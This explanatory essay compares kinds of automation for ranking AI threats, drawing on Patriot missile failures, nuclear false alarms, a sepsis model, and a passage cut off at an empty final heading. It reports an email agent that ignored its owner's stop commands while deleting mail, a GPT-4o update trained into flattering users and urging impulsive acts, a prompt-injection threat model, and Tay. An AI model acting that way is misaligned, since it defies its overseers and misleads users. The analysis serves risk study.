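# Which Differences Between Kinds of Automation Matter Most for Ranking AI Threats

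## Three kinds of automation and the properties that cut across them

Automation is the use of technology to do tasks with little or no human involvement. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines it as a device or system independently doing something that a human used to do. That definition covers a thermostat, a spam filter and a program that runs someone's email account. People who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and people who write laws about it, often use one term for the whole range. Whether that is a problem depends on which differences between these systems affect how likely they are to do harm, how bad the harm can get, and whether anyone can put it right afterwards.

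### Rules, trained models and agents

Fixed-rule automation is software that carries out instructions people wrote in full. A simple thermostat switches the boiler on below 19 degrees and off above 20. Nothing in it comes from data, and anyone who has the rule can work out beforehand what the device will do with any reading. (Knowing that is not the same as knowing that the rule suits every situation.)

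A narrow machine learning system is a model trained on data to do one kind of task, such as scoring, classifying or predicting. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers train a model on many messages that people have marked as junk or not junk, rather than writing a definition of spam. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until its scores mostly agree with the marks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, contrasts narrow systems like this with general-purpose AI, which can do a variety of tasks.

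An AI agent is a system, usually built on a general-purpose model, that plans and takes many steps with tools to reach a goal. For example, an email agent told to sort out an inbox reads the mail, chooses categories, archives some messages, deletes others, drafts replies and checks the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar definition but adds that an agent does this "with little to no human oversight". That condition is awkward because the same software would apparently stop being an agent if someone switched on an approval button. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) instead treats being an agent as a matter of degree, and criticizes most writing on the subject for ignoring the gradations.

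Most products combine more than one kind of automation. In a spam filter, a trained model scores each message, and a fixed rule moves everything above a certain score to the junk folder. An agent with a company credit card may run inside a fixed rule that blocks any payment above fifty pounds. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) describes a router, in which the model picks the next action from a menu that people have fixed. Weapons can also combine learned and fixed parts. A trained image classifier identifies a shape as a tank, and a fixed rule launches the missile if the shape lies inside a box on the map. If the classifier mistakes something else in the box for a tank, the rule still launches the missile. Such a weapon doesn't fit neatly into one kind of automation, which is one reason to look at properties instead.

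### Threat models, and putting them in order

A threat model describes the source, steps and outcome of a possible harm. In one possible threat model for the email agent, a stranger sends a message with instructions hidden in the text, the agent treats them as if they came from its owner, and it forwards the owner's bank statements to the stranger. Writing out the steps shows where someone could interrupt them. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the common threat models among major AI developers involve their products helping to build biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research.

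Nobody has enough staff to work on every threat model, so threat models have to be ranked. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that the international standard ISO 31000 advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then allocating effort in proportion to the expected harm, which is probability times severity (*p* × *s*).

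Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the same result, one expected death, for a fault with a one-in-ten chance of killing ten people and a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million. But the smaller kind of fault happens often enough for people to learn from it and fix the cause, whereas the larger one may come without warning and leave no chance to try again. A ranking of threats should therefore consider the worst outcome and the chance of recovery separately, alongside likelihood.

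How much anyone can do about a threat also matters when ranking it. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, see one another's reasoning and may revise their answers. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. With pragmatic countermeasures, that number fell to five. Someone with a small budget might sensibly start with a risk that countermeasures would reduce, even if a graver one is harder to reduce. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and no risk fell below 5% even with countermeasures, so the order of the risks is easier to believe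 than the percentages themselves.

The panel rated dangers such as false information and the centralisation of power. Those ratings give a regulator little help in deciding whether to inspect the spam filter or the email agent next. Developers' own documents may not help much either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer chose which categories of danger to track before writing its threat models, and found little evidence that it ranked them systematically.

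### Three candidates and their duller rivals

Bengio and colleagues call a property or condition a risk factor if it can raise the likelihood or severity of harm. Three properties are obvious candidates for the risk factor that separates ordinary software from dangerous AI.

A system learns after deployment if what it encounters in use changes how it behaves. A spam filter that updates itself whenever a user clicks "not junk" has this property, but a filter whose weights stay frozen after release does not, even though it learned from data during training. An agent that keeps notes and acts differently because of them also counts, even if its weights never change.

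An open-ended goal either has no natural point at which it is finished ("keep my customers happy") or leaves the means open ("get me a refund"). "Delete everything from this sender that is more than a year old" has a clear end and specifies the means. Theorists who expect capable systems to seek power consider open-endedness the most important property. A task can be difficult without being open-ended. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, a low grade for the complexity of its goal. Its play is extraordinarily intricate, but its only aim is to win, and the game ends.

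In self-modification, a system changes its own code, tools or weights, or builds its successor. This overlaps with learning after deployment, and the most useful way to distinguish them is probably by who wrote the procedure for change. A filter that retrains every night is learning, because it follows a procedure its engineers wrote, while an agent that rewrites its retraining procedure is modifying itself.

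The rival properties have less to do with intelligence, and the most important may be access, meaning the equipment, accounts and decisions a system can act on without a person approving each act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions, though both could use the same underlying model. They treat access as part of what they call efficacy, which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, and they grade it from 0 to 5. A system that only observes gets 0 in every environment. One that can take a few limited actions in the physical world gets 3, and so does one with considerably more power that has to work through people. They offer these grades as heuristics, so the exact numbers should not carry much weight. But they seem right to grade a system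 higher when it can do more or when its surroundings matter more, which fits a remark by Saeri and colleagues that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another.

Generality, the range of tasks a system can do, mostly affects how well people can foresee problems, because a general-purpose model can be deployed in settings where nobody tested it. It doesn't predict direct physical harm well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo self-driving car as less general than ChatGPT-3.5, OpenAI's chatbot of 2022, but two grades higher on efficacy.

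Two other rival properties are speed and the number of copies. A clerk who misunderstands a rule makes the mistake one file at a time, and a colleague may understand the rule correctly. Software that misapplies the rule on ten thousand machines makes the mistake ten thousand times in a morning, all in the same direction. The last rival property is how easily someone can stop a system or undo what it did. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include part of this in their efficacy grades, which depend partly on whether actions in an environment can be reversed. The physical world, where changes can't simply be reset, gets higher grades than a simulation. They suggest speed of action as a possible addition to the grades.

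### Why the older scales measure something else

Engineers have graded automation for about half a century, but their scales may not work for ranking AI threats. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and examined how the operator's role changed with the degree of automation. Their ten-level scale begins with the person doing everything. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests options, acts if the person approves, and acts and then reports back. At the top level, it decides and acts without regard to the person.

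Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the single scale of automation into four, so that designers could set separate levels for acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A medical system might automate nearly all of the analysis and none of the treatment. They also stressed that automation changes what people do and doesn't merely replace it. A pilot who once flew the aircraft now watches a machine fly it, which is a different job that can go wrong in different ways.

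The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recalls in a 2020 paper on the site of the STS Roundtable that Sheridan was surprised by how seriously people took the published levels. The car industry's levels of driving automation still follow the same idea. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much programmers are willing to hand over to AI, uses five levels based on who decides and who acts, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) bases its five levels on the role left to the user.

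All of these scales measure how involved a person is and leave out what the system can do. A thermostat belongs at or near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's ladder because it reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off without anyone's approval. A chatbot that explains to a would-be poisoner how to make a toxin is clearly the greater threat, but it belongs near the bottom because a human does all of the acting.

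*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can vary without changing the model. For the same reason, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) concludes that capability tests are not enough and that evaluators should also measure how much involvement an agent requests from its user. Systems with the same autonomy can also differ in what they can act on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo the same autonomy grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 Anthropic model) with tools for operating a computer, although AlphaGo can place stones on a simulated board and Claude could click on things in a real browser.

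The ladders do give some information about danger. A human in the loop, who must approve each act before the system carries it out, has a chance to catch mistakes. That chance depends on whether the person understands what they are approving, which no level on the ladder measures.

### Changing one property at a time

A better way to compare is to change one property of a system, hold everything else constant, and consider how the change affects the likelihood of harm, the worst outcome and the chance of recovery. For most systems this is a thought experiment, so the answers are judgements.

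If the thermostat keeps learning after deployment, so that it adjusts to the household's habits, odd settings become somewhat more likely, for example after a week with guests. The worst outcome hardly changes, because the device still controls only one boiler and a reset fixes the problem. Suppose instead that the thermostat doesn't learn but its access changes, so that the same rule, with the temperatures adjusted, runs a refrigerator full of vaccines. The sensor is no more likely to stick than before, but the worst outcome is now the irreversible loss of the stock. The number of copies can also change the worst outcome. A bad update that switches on a million electric heaters in the same minute is a small nuisance in each house and possibly a serious problem for the power grid.

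The spam filter's errors do little harm because the junk folder keeps whatever the filter catches. If the filter deleted messages permanently, it would make just as many errors, but a misclassified job offer would be lost instead of sitting in the junk folder until someone looked. Learning after deployment helps the filter keep up with new tricks, but it also lets spammers with enough accounts train the filter to accept their messages by marking them "not junk".

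Suppose the filter instead gets the open-ended goal "spare this person distraction". It may misfile different messages, but little else happens because it can only output "inbox" or "junk". Changing one property at a time can therefore miss properties that matter only in combination. We can address this by repeating the change at different levels of access, for example in an email agent, which has much more access than the filter.

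In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, tried out an agent called OpenClaw, as Ahmed recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026). She tested it on a small "toy" mailbox, with an instruction to check with her before acting, and then ran it on her whole inbox. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent lost that instruction during context compaction, in which software condenses the record of a long session to make room, and it continued despite her repeated commands to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Accounts of the damage differ. Yue wrote of watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox", while the database records an attempt to delete emails.

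The case is nearly a controlled experiment, with the same agent and the same user but a different inbox. However, the change of inbox changed two things at once. The mail was real, which made the worst possible outcome worse, and there was enough of it to trigger the compaction, which made harm more likely. The loss of the instruction fits the wide definition of learning after deployment, since something the agent encountered in use changed its behaviour, but "forgetting" describes it better.

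We can vary the other properties only hypothetically. If the goal were narrowed to archiving newsletters from five named senders, a lost instruction would matter less, because the agent would have fewer ways to go wrong. If the goal stayed broad but every deleted message went to a bin for thirty days, the agent would misbehave just as often, but its owner could restore the mail that evening. A stop button that works from a phone would not make a mistake less likely, but it would limit the loss to what the agent can delete before its owner finds the phone.

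Self-modification is harder to judge. An agent that could rewrite its own standing instructions might permanently drop the rule about checking first, so restarting the agent would no longer bring the rule back. The damage would still be limited to what the agent could access, but access to the mailbox can extend to most of a person's other accounts, because their password resets arrive there.

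## Fixed rules with lethal consequences: Patriot missiles and nuclear false alarms

The Patriot, an American air defence missile system, and the computers in American and Soviet nuclear warning systems ran on fixed rules, as a thermostat does. They had narrow tasks and could not learn in use or change their own code. Failures involving the Patriot contributed to 31 deaths in two wars, and false nuclear warnings sent American bomber crews to their aircraft three times in seven months.

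### A tenth of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the air base there never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

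A Patriot radar first searches a wide area. When it picks up something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The system then ignores everything outside a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a Scud and can engage it.

The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers (32, 33, 34 and so on), and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form, just as a third has none in decimals. The digits run 0.000110011001100... without end, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the rest. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored number was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about 0.000000095.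 Every tick of the clock therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second. By the time of the attack the battery had been running for about 100 hours:

- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks
- 3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 seconds = 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO put the shift in the range gate at 687 metres, which assumes a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres. Either shift was large enough for the Patriot to lose its target, which by GAO's figures happened once the gate had moved about 137 metres, after 20 hours.

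Skeel noticed that the rounding error alone should have been harmless. The computer tracks a missile using the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by the same one part in a million, the difference between them is also wrong by one part in a million, which is negligible. But to cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting the time, and they put it in only some of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer was then subtracting a slightly wrong time from a nearly right one, so the whole accumulated error stayed in the answer.

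On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of running. At that rate, after 20 hours the shift reaches 50 percent and the system loses track of a Scud, but Army officials did not calculate this. They assumed that nobody ran a Patriot that long, because its designers had meant it to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours at each stop. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

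A battery with a correct clock might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds. The deaths show that people had come to rely on the system to protect their lives, but because of the rounding error it did not fire at the incoming Scud.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake and fired at their own side. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. According to the British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery as the Tornado began its descent.

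The software had applied its rules correctly. It classified objects by characteristics such as their flight profile and whether they answered an electronic identification signal. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado did not answer because its identification equipment had a fault that the crew didn't know about. Simpler, unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used might have identified it, but the battery had not loaded them.

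The soldiers had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They followed the rules of engagement and launched. The board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

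On 2 April two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his carrier (The Register, 2004). This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during thirty days in which coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so a rule that misidentifies one friendly flight in 4,000 would produce about as many false targets as real ones. Patriots shot down two aircraft in those 41,000 flights, which is a much lower error rate, but three people died.

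The Board nevertheless judged the missile defence a substantial success. None of the nine missiles did any damage, and the Board counted eight of the interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It described the operating protocol as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software, and thought this design would be needed against heavy missile attacks. The design was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft, and the Board recommended more operator involvement and control. That would presumably slow the response to a heavy attack, so the right amount of automation depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft the battery is likely to face.

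### Nuclear attacks that existed only on screens

Far more is at stake with nuclear warning computers than with a Patriot battery, but the American ones could not fire anything. They informed the people who decided what to do. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, collected data from satellites and radars and sent its assessment to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers.

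On 9 November 1979, screens at these posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Missile crews went on heightened alert, and at least ten fighters took off. The President's airborne command post also took off, without the President aboard. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. According to that account, NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and nobody could explain how the simulated data reached the live display. In both accounts, the attack looked real because people had designed the simulation to look real. Staff contacted the radar sites, which had detected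 no missiles. Wright adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough to allow some scepticism from the start.

The next alarm looked much less like an attack. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, states that the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles at about 2:26 in the morning and more eighteen seconds later. The duty controller ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

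In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs one night's false alarm minute by minute. The alert lasted 33 minutes, during which a display cleared and then filled again. At one point the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, and later a display, probably the Pentagon's, showed 220 that had already landed.

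Air Force staff told the senators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Hart and Goldwater therefore denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. But in testimony to Congress in 1985, GAO said American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

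One phone call supports the more worried view. At 3 a.m., Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, heard from his military assistant that 2,200 missiles were on their way. According to an account quoted by the National Security Archive, he was a minute from calling the President when the assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. That account puts the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 is closer to the 2,020 missiles on the June display than to the 1,400 in November. If Kimball is right, the command posts doubted the warning within minutes, but the White House was slow to learn of their doubts.

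In the Soviet Union, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov faced a similar decision on 26 September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how he commanded an early-warning bunker south of Moscow at a time of high tension. The computer reported one American missile, then four more. According to the AI Incident Database, a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for launches. Unlike in 1980, every component may have been working, but the system produced a false alarm when the satellite had an unusual view of the Earth.

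Petrov treated the warning as a false alarm, which BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) describes as a breach of his instructions. He reasoned that the United States would begin a war with far more than five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also doubted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. There were other officers and checks between Petrov and a launch, so the popular story that he alone prevented a war is probably exaggerated.

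### Why the warning crews caught the errors and the Patriot crew did not

In all these cases, people were in the loop in some sense. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, but they lacked a second source of information and the time to use it. They had a minute, their own screen and a relayed radio link. The Strategic Air Command had two displays of submarine-launched missiles, one fed by NORAD and one directly by the sensors, and it could telephone NORAD. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, although a missile from a submarine could arrive much sooner.

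The warning crews also had much more practice with false alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly seven a day, in which the command posts discussed changes to the sensors or readings that turned out not to be threatening. Another 147 conferences concerned possible threats to North America, and only four of those events went to the next level, where more senior officers joined. Someone who has seen thousands of harmless readings has a reasonable idea of what one looks like. The Patriot crew's training, by contrast, had not focused on identifying false alarms. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators' skills in tracking other aircraft had atrophied because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years.

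Even experienced people trusted the machine too much. Podvig is puzzled that on 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called in senior officers when everyone already believed the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, he did it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Three days later, when staff knew the system was producing bad numbers, the Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their bombers again. It did not stand them down until 13 minutes after the other command posts had ended their conference.

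Telling operators to be more suspicious would not solve this, because it could cause the opposite failure. Hart and Goldwater worried that stray data might arrive just before a real attack and that staff would spend the few available minutes looking for a fault. A useful instruction has to specify what to check. Before June 1980, the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

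### What the systems could set in motion

The old order also shows that an automated system can have access through a person. An officer formally approved the alert, but under orders to react to any indication, the officer provided very little check on the system. A faulty chip in Colorado could therefore start bomber engines across the country. It could do no more than that, because a nuclear attack required decisions by senior military and civilian leaders, who had no such standing order.

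If the chip had failed in the same way but the warning system had had more control over weapons, the fault would have been no more likely, but the worst outcome would have been nuclear war. The Soviet Union moved partway toward such a system in the 1980s with Perimeter, which the National Security Archive describes as semi-automatic. If Perimeter lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, among other conditions, a few officers in a bunker could launch the missiles. Requiring actual explosions would have screened out an error like Petrov's clouds. But a more convincing error could have led to a launch, with little besides those officers to prevent it.

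Time matters much as access does. A slower decision would probably have saved the Tornado, and Brzezinski's next phone call came with only a minute left. By contrast, the Patriot's clock error at Dhahran grew for days, so anyone who knew about it had ample time to restart the computer. The Army did not use that time because its warning did not say when the error would become dangerous.

These systems didn't learn, pursue open-ended goals or modify themselves, so their failures show only that an automated system can be lethal without doing so. Any of the three could still cause worse harm.

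### Whether the technique matters at all

Drawing on the 1980 case, Podvig suggests more broadly that it may matter little whether nuclear command uses old-fashioned technology or sophisticated AI, and that the design of the network and the assumptions behind it may matter more. If so, there would be little point in sorting automated systems by how they work, and a regulator should ask only what they are connected to.

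He seems right about severity. The argument for also considering the technique is that it affects how easily people can find a fault and keep it fixed. GAO's auditors could check the Patriot's error by calculating how far the gate would be off after 8, 20 or 100 hours. The error stayed the same after the Army discovered it, and correcting the conversion removed it from every battery that received the new software. People could also inspect the 2003 criteria and rewrite them to be narrower.

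After the first June alarm, NORAD kept its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, which recurred on 6 June. Engineers then removed the missile numbers from the line-check message and added a display of what NORAD was sending out, which its staff had been unable to see. After the 1979 alarm, the Air Force built a separate $16 million facility to keep tests off the live computers, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD had asked for a separate test system before that alarm but was told there was no money.

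Faults in systems with fixed rules can still be hard to diagnose. NORAD could not replicate the 1979 failure, and the suspected chip did not fail again in later tests. Podvig points out that a chip inserting 2s does not quite explain displays of 6 and 9,000 missiles on other days. Repairs can also introduce faults, as the half-finished improvement to the Patriot's clock did. Fixed rules help most when the fault lies in a written rule, and less when it lies in worn hardware or in how an organisation runs its tests.

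The technique may also affect whether people notice an error. Random 2s produced numbers that made no sense as an attack, which helped the staff dismiss them. Podvig imagines a screen on which an AI system presents its assessment instead of a count of missiles. A call to NORAD might not settle the matter, he writes, if NORAD's own staff did not know how the system had produced the assessment. Ordinary software can also produce a plausible false picture, as the 1979 simulation did. But in 1979 the staff could check with the radar sites, whose readings did not depend on the computer that was wrong. If the AI system also interpreted the radar data, checking with the sites would be much less useful.

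## Learning after release: a sepsis alarm, a chatbot update and agents with memory

The Patriot's clock error was predictable because the software did not change during use. When a system's behaviour does change during use, measurements made before its release may no longer hold. People call several kinds of such change "learning", and the remedies differ.

### Four things called learning

In continuous weight updating, software adjusts a model's weights while the model is in use, without anyone approving each change. The self-updating spam filter works this way. In periodic retraining, the maker collects data, trains and tests a new version, then replaces the old one with it. The weights don't change between releases.

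An agent with stored memory saves notes about past tasks, and software adds the relevant ones to the model's input before the next task. The model's weights stay the same, but it may act differently because its input has changed.

Sometimes the patients or customers change after deployment, and a model with fixed weights receives inputs unlike its training data. Specialists call the resulting loss of performance dataset shift. A user may be unable to tell this from learning after deployment, but the model itself has not changed.

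The big chatbots combine memory with periodic retraining. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all carry information from one conversation into later ones, and their makers changed the weights by releasing new versions. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o alone in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### A sepsis alarm with fixed weights

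Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It is hard to recognise early, when treatment helps most. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

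Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

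The model raised alerts for 6,971 patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 843 of the patients with alerts, about 12%, had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case.

The two AUC figures differ because Epic and the University of Michigan team evaluated the model differently, not because it changed after release. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so to some extent it was using signs that doctors had already noticed something to predict that they would notice sepsis. The Michigan team used a different definition of sepsis and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.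 Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

A hospital could have found this problem on the first day by testing the model on its own records, but its result would not have shown how well the model worked at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the original model from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse performance in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

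The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals were cancelling planned operations. Daily alerts still rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained about them.

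The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, and it may not have fallen. The remaining patients were sicker, so more of them may have needed an alert. But hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, and even a correct alert about a COVID patient could lead staff to follow the wrong routine. So even a model that never changes needs someone to monitor it and a way to switch it off.

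### The cost of leaving a model alone

Epic released a second version in 2022. It corrected some of the earlier design choices and let each hospital adjust the model's parameters using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had done so. The new version reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version, running silently on the same patients, reached 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse at every site.

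The new alarm still produces many false alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. Even so, the new alarm is clearly better than its predecessor, and patients in a hospital that refused all updates would be worse off. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the 2018 model, four years after the Michigan results.

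Retraining on hospital records is also difficult because the alarm influences what goes into them. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture. Wong and colleagues used such orders to decide who had sepsis, which could make the alarm look more accurate than it was. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small here. The effect would matter more if a maker trained the next version on reactions to the last one.

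### A chatbot retrained to please

OpenAI did something like this in April 2025, when it released an update to all users of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The model learned this behaviour when OpenAI trained the new version, partly on users' reactions to answers, rather than during live conversations.

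OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the answers are scored with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the result depends on how much weight each one gets. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful, but users can also prefer answers that agree with them.

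Adding a useful signal can make a model worse. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the main signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.53. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

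OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI added in a longer account that the update also contained changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that they did so broadly.

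The update generally did well on OpenAI's usual tests of mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it, but the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up clicks that had helped to cause the problem, so a flattering model was likely to do well. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were positive.

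The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The recovery was fast because OpenAI had kept a working older model and controlled every copy, but it could not undo anything people had done on the model's advice over those few days.

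The usual precedent is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from the people who talked to it and put on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours, a group of users got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Some of the worst posts came from users who told Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Tay's users were also trying to corrupt it, while people who clicked thumbs-up in ChatGPT were only saying what they liked.

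### Agents that draw the wrong lesson

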